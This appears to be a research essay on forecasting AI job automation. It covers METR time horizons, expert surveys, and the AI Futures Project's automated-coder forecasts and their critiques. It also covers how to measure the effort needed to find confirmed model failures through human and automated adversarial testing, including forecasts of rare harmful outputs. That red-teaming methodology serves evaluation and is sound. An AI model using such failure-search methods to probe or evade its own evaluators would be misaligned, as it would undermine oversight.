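The forecast for the website is based partly on METR's time horizon. The researcher expected the 50% horizon to reach about a day by the end of 2026 and thought the website would take a person several days. The horizon has since reportedly reached about a work week, so the same reasoning would now give an earlier date.

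For publishing, the researcher noted that horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but doubled about as fast, roughly twice a year. A headline horizon of five hours therefore corresponds to 3 to 7.5 minutes on visual tasks. Reaching two hours would take four to just over five doublings, which puts the date between early and late 2028, a range that includes the researcher's estimate.

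There was no trend to extend for the article, so that date is a guess. The researcher thought AI would improve more slowly at writing than at programming because the quality of writing is harder to measure and writing pays less. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs and 350,000 writing jobs, and the typical software engineer earns nearly twice as much as the typical writer. The researcher found the article easier than the website, but expected AI to take longer to master the article.

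Even if AI could do all three tasks by early 2029, the researcher would not necessarily lose the job by then. The tasks were only a sample of the work, and not the hardest part of it. If AI took them over, the researcher would spend more time on other work. For example, Epoch's staff prepare questions before recording a podcast. If Claude wrote better questions, the bottleneck would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. The researcher expects AI to do large parts of the job between 2027 and 2029 and the job to last a handful of years longer.

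The probabilities are one person's judgment after short trials, and a more skilled user might have got better results. The point about bottlenecks matters more for forecasting, because people often don't notice a task until the tasks around it are automated. Anyone who lists a job's tasks today and predicts when AI will do the last one will therefore probably predict too early a date.

### What surveys show

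AI researchers also give later dates for occupations than for tasks, but the difference is much larger than these arguments can explain. AI Impacts, which surveys people who publish at leading AI venues, asks when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the years by which respondents gave each a 50% chance.

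| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 figures, which come from 2,778 researchers. The latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives both dates.

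The 20-task calculation doesn't explain why the second date is later, because the first question already requires machines to do every task, including the last one in each job. If an occupation is a set of tasks, the second date shouldn't be later. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap either, since both definitions concern what machines could do. But Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring deployment, and some respondents may have read the question the same way.

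In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for generations. Probably few do. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but suggest that the definitions and wording contribute. "Every occupation" may make people think of priests and nurses, while "every task" sounds like a question about intelligence. The sensible reading is that 2042 and 2098 are two answers to nearly the same question, so it is hard to put much weight on either.

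The survey results also call for caution because only 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and the sample probably includes too few from the leading AI companies. The answers also predate most of the progress described above. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the past 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had expected even slower progress than the experts.

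Some surveys ask how much AI will be used instead of what it will be able to do. Portfolio reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. Assisting with work is also a much weaker standard than doing it without a person.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to consider a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. According to NDTV, the economists expected the share of American adults in the labor force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the decline. They evidently thought that most people who work today would still have work to do.

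Workers disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what the consequences would be. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and a sample of American workers about their own jobs. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of the workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

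## Forecasting one job: when AI replaces a company's programmers

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed forecast of when AI will automate a single job, that of a programmer at a company that develops AI. The group sets a threshold for the job, models how quickly AI is approaching it, and publishes its inputs so that others can change them.

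The threshold is the automated coder, the point at which such a company would rather lay off its programmers than give up AI.

The company doesn't have to lay anyone off. Suppose its programmers would produce 100 units of work a month without AI, AI would produce 110 without the programmers, and together they produce 300. The AI is an automated coder, but firing the programmers would reduce the company's output by almost two thirds. The threshold is still demanding, because AI working alone would produce very little if it couldn't do some essential part of the job.

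The group forecasts programming first because it expects the automation of programming to speed up the automation of other work. In the scenario that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, and the faster research soon produces AI that surpasses people at other work. Programming is also the job for which METR's time horizons provide the most data.

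### From a time horizon to a date

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the group's current model, the AI Futures Model. A forecaster starts by choosing the time horizon and success rate that AI needs for the job. The model converts these into a level of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. A new algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing power doubles the effective compute of the same chips. The model then simulates when effective compute will reach the required level.

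With this conversion, a forecast can include the causes of progress. The time horizon grows more slowly if companies add computing power more slowly, and faster if AI helps researchers find better algorithms.

A simpler version of the forecast leaves all this out and only counts how many times the time horizon has to double. METR's 80% horizon was about three hours in May 2026. Kokotajlo's median estimates in April were that an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one year and that the horizon doubles every four months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's 2025 forecast equates two work-years with 4,000 hours, so one year should mean 2,000 hours of work. Going from 3 hours to 2,000 takes 9.4 doublings, or a little over 37 months, which gives June 2029. If "one year" meant all 8,760 hours in a calendar year, the date would be eight or nine months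 later.

Kokotajlo's median in April was mid-2028, a year earlier than the plain version gives, partly because the model includes AI's contribution to AI research. For example, if progress runs one and a half times as fast during the second half of the 9.4 doublings, the doublings take 31 months and end in December 2028.

The time horizon may also grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it, the 9.4 doublings take 25 months and end in June 2028. That date happens to match Kokotajlo's median, although he used the full model, in which both effects can operate at once.

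His median had been late 2029 three months earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons for the change, including METR's new set of tasks and results from newer AI models. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and cut the required horizon from three years to one. In the plain version, the shorter doubling time makes the date about 16 months earlier, and the lower requirement makes it another six months earlier. Measurements support the new doubling time, but Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is much weaker evidence. Eli Lifland, the group's other main forecaster, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

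### The 2025 model

The group's earlier model had a harder milestone, the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. Using 5% of its computing power, the company would also have to be able to run 30 agents at that speed for every human research engineer it has.

They estimated the date in two ways. One was to start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon on METR's measure, 15 minutes, and assume it would double about every 4.5 months. They chose the 80% success rate with little confidence. They thought a rate somewhat below 50% would be enough if AI's strengths were as evenly spread as those of a company's human engineers, but that the uneven AI of 2025 might need over 90%. A rate of 80% lies between the two, and METR already published figures for it.

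The required horizon was even harder to choose. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to handle real projects that take the best engineers six months. He estimated that this was equivalent to a horizon of ten years on METR's tidier tasks, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic estimated six weeks.

The other method began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a computer can score. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when AI would match the best people on it, then added time for each remaining difference from real work. Lifland's median estimates included three months for AI to handle large, complex programs, six for it to work without tests that check its work, and seven for it to become fast and cheap enough. His estimates for all the differences add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress, compared with 75 for the professional forecasters at the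 company FutureSearch.

In both methods, a computer picked a random value for most of the inputs, calculated the resulting date, and repeated this many times. The time-horizon method gave a median of 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic. Lifland's overall forecast was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033, because they also considered factors outside the models.

These dates are consistent with the scenario's title. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in a later note to *AI 2027* that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still put more than half of the probability on later years, because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but not decades before it.

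### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of this model and its code. The main objection was to the model's superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this kind of growth a 45% chance, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Many curves grow faster than an exponential, and titotal found no good argument for choosing this one or for setting the reduction at exactly 10%.

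The choice matters because the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times are 4, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to only 40 months. If the first doubling starts in May 2026, AI would reach every possible time horizon by September 2029. Raising the required time horizon from one year to a thousand years would delay the forecast by only ten months, compared with 40 months under a constant doubling time.

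The starting horizon also has little effect on the forecast. According to titotal, a Reddit user reran the 2025 model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in the middle of 2026. Measurements of what AI can do today therefore give the forecast little support.

titotal also objected that the model treated the starting horizon as exact, despite METR's wide margins of error, and that many other inputs were guesses. Even the runs labeled exponential grew faster than that, because the model added AI's help with research on top.

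Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He agreed that a graph the group had shared on social media didn't represent the model's typical results. He also accepted that the RE-Bench dates didn't fit the time-horizon trend well, and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out.

The group also withdrew its argument that growth was superexponential because companies were releasing new models sooner after finishing them. As titotal explained, shorter delays make progress look faster to the public than it is. If one model comes out seven months after it is finished and the next comes out after one month, the time between their releases is six months shorter than the time between their completion dates.

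Lifland still defended superexponential growth. He argued that an AI able to do a 100-year project would need few new skills for a 1,000-year project, while going from a one-day project to a ten-day one might require many. titotal doubted this, partly because AI can learn short tasks from plentiful examples and tutorials, which are scarcer for long tasks. Lifland also defended using guesses, arguing that leaving out an important influence because nobody has measured it amounts to guessing that its effect is zero.

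He is right about that, but it doesn't justify this particular curve. Without the curve, and without AI's help with research, Jurkovic's inputs give the end of 2028 and Lifland's give spring 2031. The critique therefore weakens the case for 2027 considerably, but a date around 2030 is still plausible.

Data since then don't settle the argument. METR's 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in March 2025 to about three hours in May 2026, or 3.6 doublings in 14 months. That rise would take 14 months on the disputed curve and 16 months at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. METR's margins of error are much too wide to show which fits better.

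The group had meanwhile replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later, in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. titotal had also questioned those early speed-ups.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

By August 2026, the group had become less satisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They also say that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth, which can change the forecast date enormously. They therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder requires.

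The one they prefer is coding speed-up, the factor by which AI accelerates the work of an AI company's programmers. A factor of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track how far the factor exceeds 1 and assume that this excess grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = h × log2((U1 − 1) / (U0 − 1))

U0 is the speed-up today, U1 is the speed-up at which AI counts as an automated coder, and h is the doubling time of the excess, meaning the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for U0, 20 for U1 and five months for h. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table shows how this date changes with each input.

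| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

The choice of threshold makes little difference to the forecast date. Using the full model's median of 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. This is an advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where plausible thresholds range from weeks to centuries.

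The main difficulty with this method is that nobody knows the current speed-up from AI. A METR study that compared programmers' work with and without AI found factors of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic staff's estimates averaged 4. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise, and the forecast dates for 1.2 and 4 are 20 months apart.

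The doubling time comes mostly from the same kind of survey. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They point out that exaggeration doesn't distort the doubling time if employees exaggerate by the same proportion each time. That assumption may be optimistic, since enthusiasm for AI could well have grown along with its abilities. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

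The other addition is revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which has been rising by roughly 15 points a year. A forecaster guesses how much the leading company will earn when it first has an automated coder, then finds the capability level that corresponds to that revenue. If the guess is ten times today's revenue, the automated coder is a year away at the historical rate. The group's median estimate is that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year, which would put the automated coder 14 to 17 months away.

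Revenue is easier to check than speed-up, but it measures programming ability less directly, because a company can also earn more by raising its profit margin or using more of its computers to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, which he took as a reason for more confidence. This is only weak evidence, because he chose the inputs to all three. The group admits that its existing views may have influenced its members' choices, though they mostly avoided looking at the results first. Lifland, however, looked at the results of the simple speed-up calculation before choosing his inputs for it.

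The three forecasters also ended up far apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without a government or company slowing it down. Lifland and Halstead set their dates later than the dates their model produced, to allow for mistakes in the model and for obstacles it leaves out, such as a shortage of good training data.

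### Checking the forecast against the scenario

Because *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, the group can also compare its pace with actual progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In April 2026, the group estimated that progress at this rate would bring an automated coder in 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the 65% figure to about 75% in July.

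The 65% average combines very different results. An article on the blog Second Thoughts objected that, by the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The average came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction and later exceeded it.

This is awkward for the group because speed-up is now the measure it trusts most. Part of the shortfall behind the 17% came from the group lowering its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

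### The November 2026 forecasts

The speed-up estimates changed again on November 5, when METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

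The update focuses on the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone beyond the automated coder. A company with this AI would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes a comment in which Lifland says his median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. An AI that could replace researchers should also be able to do their programming, so an automated coder should arrive no later.

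Lifland and colleagues reached their forecast by several routes. Research taste, in the table, means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
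| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date is the least convincing. If something happens that was very unlikely under a model, the few runs that predicted it may have done so because of extreme inputs, which then determine the rest of the forecast. The model may also be wrong in some other way, or METR's estimate may be too high. The authors looked for reasons their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model gave a later date.

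Outsiders can't check METR's estimate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report because it could have helped competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. thezvi thinks the group was right to move its dates forward but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

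The strongest evidence for a later date comes from work inside other companies. Naam's 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks is 16 minutes, and reaching 2,000 hours from there would take almost 13 doublings. At four months per doubling, the automated coder would arrive in early 2031 instead of mid-2029.

But that calculation applies a threshold for METR's tidy tasks to messy real work. Lifland's 2025 estimate treated six months of real work as equivalent to ten years on METR's scale. Dividing by the same factor of 20 turns Kokotajlo's one-year requirement into 100 hours of real work. Starting from 16 minutes, AI would reach that level by August 2029, almost the same date as in the plain version.

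The slow growth of the horizon on real work is therefore a bigger problem for the forecast than its short length. If the horizon on OpenAI's tasks doubles every eight months instead of every four, the date moves from August 2029 to the middle of 2032. But Naam's evidence of slow growth covers only four months and includes little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published enough detail. METR's evidence of an acceleration comes from Anthropic alone, so progress may really be faster there than at OpenAI.

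## Measuring how hard it is to find a failure

A forecaster who makes an adversarial estimate also needs a quantity to track. The obvious one is search effort, the number of tries, hours or dollars needed to find one confirmed failure. A failure is confirmed when independent people agree that the model got a question wrong. If search effort keeps rising, the forecaster can estimate when looking for failures will stop being practical.

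### From a failure rate to a search cost

Suppose the accounting firm's AI gets 1% of invoices wrong, and a partner tests it on invoices she picks at random. Each try has a 1% chance of turning up a mistake, however many she has already made. With a failure rate of f, the average is:

tries per failure = 1 / f

If each try has a 1% chance of finding a failure, finding one takes 100 tries on average. Half of searches will end within 69 tries, but about one in twenty will take more than 300.

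Another partner has noticed that the AI often misreads handwritten receipts. If he finds mistakes 20 times as often as chance would, he needs only five tries:

tries per failure = 1 / (m × f)

Here m is the searcher's advantage over random choice, so how hard a failure is to find depends on the searcher as much as on the AI. If the AI's failure rate falls to a tenth of what it was while its testers become ten times better at guessing its weak points, a failure is just as hard to find as before.

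A random search that finds no failures still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the AI fails a fraction f of the time, the chance that n random tries all succeed is (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3 / f. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tries without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the AI fails less than 1% of the time, and after 3,000, less than 0.1% of the time.

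The rule holds only for questions drawn in the same way, so a model's successes on one kind of question don't show how often it will fail on another. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that leading models correctly answered over 90% of well-formed questions about recent news. When the researchers added a small false detail to each question, such as the wrong person or date, Grok 4 still got 70% right, but GPT-5 got only 19%, on a test with six options per question. At over 90% accuracy, it takes more than ten ordinary questions, on average, to find one error. With the altered questions, it took an average of 1.2 to find one from GPT-5.

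### Experiments from 2019 to 2021

The best records of how much effort it takes to find a failure come from experiments on models far weaker than today's. Their numbers are out of date, but the experiments show how to measure that effort.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid crowd workers to fool language models. Each worker read a short passage and wrote a statement to fit an assigned label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither). The model then had to guess the label. For example, one passage described a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby field. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which is correct, but the model chose "neither". If the model chose the right label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. After each round, the researchers trained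 a stronger model, partly on the examples from that round.

| Round | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 3 min 19 s |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 5 min 55 s |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 4 min 44 s |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 5 min 37 s |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the earlier rounds, because those used only Wikipedia. On Wikipedia passages, the number of tries more than doubled between the first round and the third, and the time rose by about 70%. Finding a confirmed error probably took more tries than this, because the count stops at an apparent error or when the worker reaches the limit. Dividing one by the confirmed error rate gives an estimate of 5.5 tries in the first round, 12.4 in the second and 14.5 for the Wikipedia passages in the third.

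Nie and colleagues point out that the increase reflects better models only if the quality of the workers and passages stayed the same. They also raised the pay in later rounds, which may have made the workers try harder. Still, fixing known failures didn't stop workers from finding new ones. The type of model used in the second round could correctly answer 69% of the first round's test questions, all of which the original model had got wrong, but workers soon found other ways to fool it.

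*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public website. It proposed measuring how good a model is by its confirmed error rate, which is the number of confirmed errors divided by the number of all examples. The rate was 33% for the same labeling task, 34% for answering questions about a passage, 35% for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 44% for detecting hate speech. These rates imply between two and three tries per failure.

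The 33% presumably describes only the newest round. It can't be an average over all the labeling examples on the site, because nearly all of them came from Adversarial NLI, where the overall rate was under 10%. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing rates between tasks, because the models and the websites' interfaces differed. They say writing and checking an Adversarial NLI example cost about a dollar. If that covers every example and not just the failures, each confirmed failure cost around $10.

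Finding failures took similar effort when the questions were about pictures. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (AdVQA), Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) showed workers a photograph and asked them for a question that the winning model from a 2020 competition would get wrong. Workers needed 5.25 tries and just under four minutes on average to find a confirmed failure.

The competition winner scored 74% on the standard test, close to people's 81%. On the questions that workers wrote to defeat it, the model scored 10% and people scored 91%. These failures matter for an adversarial estimate because most people could answer the questions easily. Other models did better, but none got more than about a third right, so the workers had mostly found weaknesses that models of the time shared. Three models, for instance, could count the cats in one picture but not the cartoon drawings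 on a cat's tie in another.

### Why other people have to confirm a failure

A searcher who claims to have fooled a model may be wrong, or may have written a question with two defensible answers. So in both experiments, two other people checked each apparent failure, and a third settled disagreements. The AdVQA checkers also rejected questions that nobody could answer from the picture alone. They rejected about 14% of the claimed failures, and the Adversarial NLI checkers rejected about half.

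Checking whether apparent failures are real matters more as models improve. Suppose the people who write test questions list a wrong answer as correct 2% of the time. If the model fails on 20% of questions, about ten in every eleven apparent failures are real. If it fails on 0.1%, only about one in 21 is real, and the rest are the writers' mistakes. Without checks, the number of tries needed to find a failure would appear to level off at around 50, even if the model became perfect.

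Checking takes time too, and a forecaster should add it to the search cost:

cost per confirmed failure = (cost of finding an apparent failure + cost of checking it) / share confirmed

If an apparent failure takes an hour to find and another hour to check, and checkers confirm one in 21, each confirmed failure takes an average of 42 hours of work. Most of that time is spent on unreliable questions, so better question writers or an automatic way to check answers could reduce it considerably without any change in the model.

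Automatic checks also make mistakes. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan wrote 100 questions for a model on Dynabench (*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, 2022). The site compared the model's answer with theirs by counting shared words, and it missed ten failures. In one, the right answer was a sequel to the film *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, but the model named the film itself. The site accepted this because most of the words matched.

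In difficult subjects, few people may be able to judge the answers. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), AI models write questions for each other and criticize the answers, and people rule only on disputed claims, of which there were 61 in the main experiment. This saves people a lot of time, but they may never see an error that all the models overlook.

### What the number depends on

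Romero Diaz and colleagues also recorded their own time, and their records show how much the time needed to find a failure depends on who is searching. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics and language technology. Working alone, they needed more than 25 minutes for each question that fooled the model, compared with four minutes for the crowd workers in AdVQA. They succeeded on 21 of 49 questions, or about once in 2.3 tries, but spent around 11 minutes on each question. Counting only tries would therefore have made the search look much easier than it was.

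With practice, the success rate of people working alone rose from zero in the first session to 61% in the fourth, excluding questions that the site or the writers had scored wrongly. They improved in part by learning how this particular model behaved. For example, it tended to give short answers, so they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot, and the model left out part of it. The measured difficulty of finding a failure will therefore be higher on a searcher's first day than a week later, even though the model is the same.

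Working together didn't make them faster. Two people took 46 minutes of combined working time per success, and three took well over an hour, partly because they disagreed about what would fool the model.

The subject also mattered. All four of their science questions fooled the model, but only 8 of 23 sports questions did. These numbers are small, and the writers knew more about some subjects than others. Still, people who can choose any subject will usually find a failure sooner than people who are assigned one.

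The effort it took to find a failure is hard to interpret unless the report states who searched, for how long, on what subjects and with what tools. The searchers' access to the model also matters, because someone who can read its reasoning, or try a question privately a hundred times, has an advantage over someone who gets one attempt. All of these conditions should stay the same if a forecaster wants to compare two years.

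### Capable according to whom?

Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) express this dependence mathematically in *Pseudointelligence*, using ideas from the theory of random numbers. A coin toss is random enough to settle who goes first in a game, unless one player has sensors and a computer that can predict how the coin will land. Whether the toss is random therefore depends on the observer. Murty and colleagues argue that an AI's abilities similarly depend on who or what is testing it, so a claim that it has some ability should specify the tester.

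In their framework, an evaluator asks a series of questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects the system as having the ability. They define:

distinction = | P(evaluator accepts the AI) − P(evaluator accepts the real ability) |

Here, the real ability means a source of acceptable answers. If the distinction is close to zero, the evaluator can't tell the AI from that source. An AI is pseudointelligent relative to a class of evaluators if, with high probability, an evaluator drawn from that class can't tell the two apart. The evaluator is allowed to study examples of the ability first, as the AI did.

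Suppose an evaluator compares the accounting firm's AI, which gets 1% of invoices wrong, with a flawless accountant, and rejects either one after a single mistake. With ten random invoices, the distinction is 0.10, so the AI would usually pass for the flawless accountant. With 300, it is 0.95. The partner who knows about the handwritten receipts finds a mistake on a fifth of his tries, so he reaches 0.89 with only ten.

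Murty and colleagues conclude that people who evaluate AI need more resources as developers put more into building it. They also argue that an evaluator derived directly from a model can't establish that model's ability, since the two may share blind spots. They don't calculate how many more questions an evaluator needs as models improve, so we can't use their framework to forecast a date. The framework does show that a forecast that "nobody can find a failure" is incomplete without specifying who will look and what resources they will have.

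### Searches run by machines

An AI model can also search for another model's failures. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) starts with an existing test and records which questions the target model gets wrong and how it reasons. A second model looks for a pattern in the mistakes and writes new questions to test whether the pattern holds. The method then discards questions that are faulty, too easy or too similar, and groups the rest by the kind of failure they cause. The method produced hundreds of descriptions of weaknesses, about ten times as many as earlier methods.

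Better models were better at finding failures. In one experiment, models wrote questions meant to draw contradictory forecasts from a target model, such as probabilities for two events that are inconsistent with the probability it gives for both happening. GPT-4o's forecasts had an average inconsistency score of 0.62 on questions written by DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 on questions written by the older Llama 3.1 70B. Models also wrote harder legal questions when they could read the target's reasoning, but reading it didn't help them write questions designed to produce false statements.

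These results make search effort harder to use as a measure of progress. If people search with the help of the newest AI, their tools improve each year along with the model they are testing, so the effort needed to find a failure could stay flat through years of rapid progress. Forecasters should keep the tools fixed if they want to isolate the model's improvement, and allow the best tools available if they want to know whether anyone can still find a failure.

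*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of a machine search more directly. Its program searches English Wikipedia, divided into 28.8 million passages. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about some of the passages, and the program gives them to the target model, then moves on to passages similar to those where the model did worst. On average, eight models got 38% of the resulting questions wrong, compared with 30% for an earlier method. This modestly reduced the tries per error, from 3.3 to 2.6, but the cost per error fell to a ninth, so most of the saving must have come from cheaper tries.

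Five students checked 1,000 of the questions with the passage in front of them and found that it supported the stated answer every time. But the model had to answer from memory. Few people could answer obscure questions about Wikipedia that way, so most of the model's errors are weak evidence about whether AI can do what people can. An adversarial estimate would require the checkers to answer under the same conditions as the model.

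A machine can also find the same weakness repeatedly, so two more recent methods try to count causes rather than errors. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches until it uses up a set budget or finds a target number of failures, then sorts the failures into groups. *ProbeAgent* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents that edit code or use websites. It builds new tasks that keep the suspected cause of a failure but change the circumstances, then checks whether the agent makes the same mistake. The effort needed to find a new cause is probably the better measure for a forecaster, because a single improvement can remove many failures with the same cause.

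### Predicting failures that a sample is too small to show

The rule of three gives only weak assurance about large-scale use. If a company tests a model 900 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.33%, or 300 failures in 90,000 uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from the same test.

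A model's answers vary, so a request that gets an acceptable answer today may get an unacceptable one if someone sends it a thousand times. The researchers estimate this probability for each request in the test instead of only noting whether the one answer they saw was bad. They then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases. For large numbers it tends to follow:

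ln(1 / Q) = C × n^(−k)

Q is roughly the probability of a bad answer to the riskiest of n requests, and C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then ln(1/Q) has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in n, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a chance of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%. The company could predict the problem even if the test produced no bad answers.

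The researchers tried this on harmful behavior rather than ordinary mistakes. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. This accuracy is useful for spotting danger but rough for predicting a date. The forecasts also depend heavily on which few risky requests the test happens to include.

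The method also assumes that later requests resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover skilled searchers, who learn from each attempt and change strategy. Jones and colleagues' formula can therefore help predict how often ordinary users will run into rare failures, but it is likely to underestimate how often determined searchers will find them.

### The missing measurement for current models

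Nobody appears to have published a comparable measure of search effort for models released in 2025 or 2026. That would mean reporting how many tries or hours people need per confirmed failure, and describing the searchers and subjects well enough for others to repeat the search with later models.

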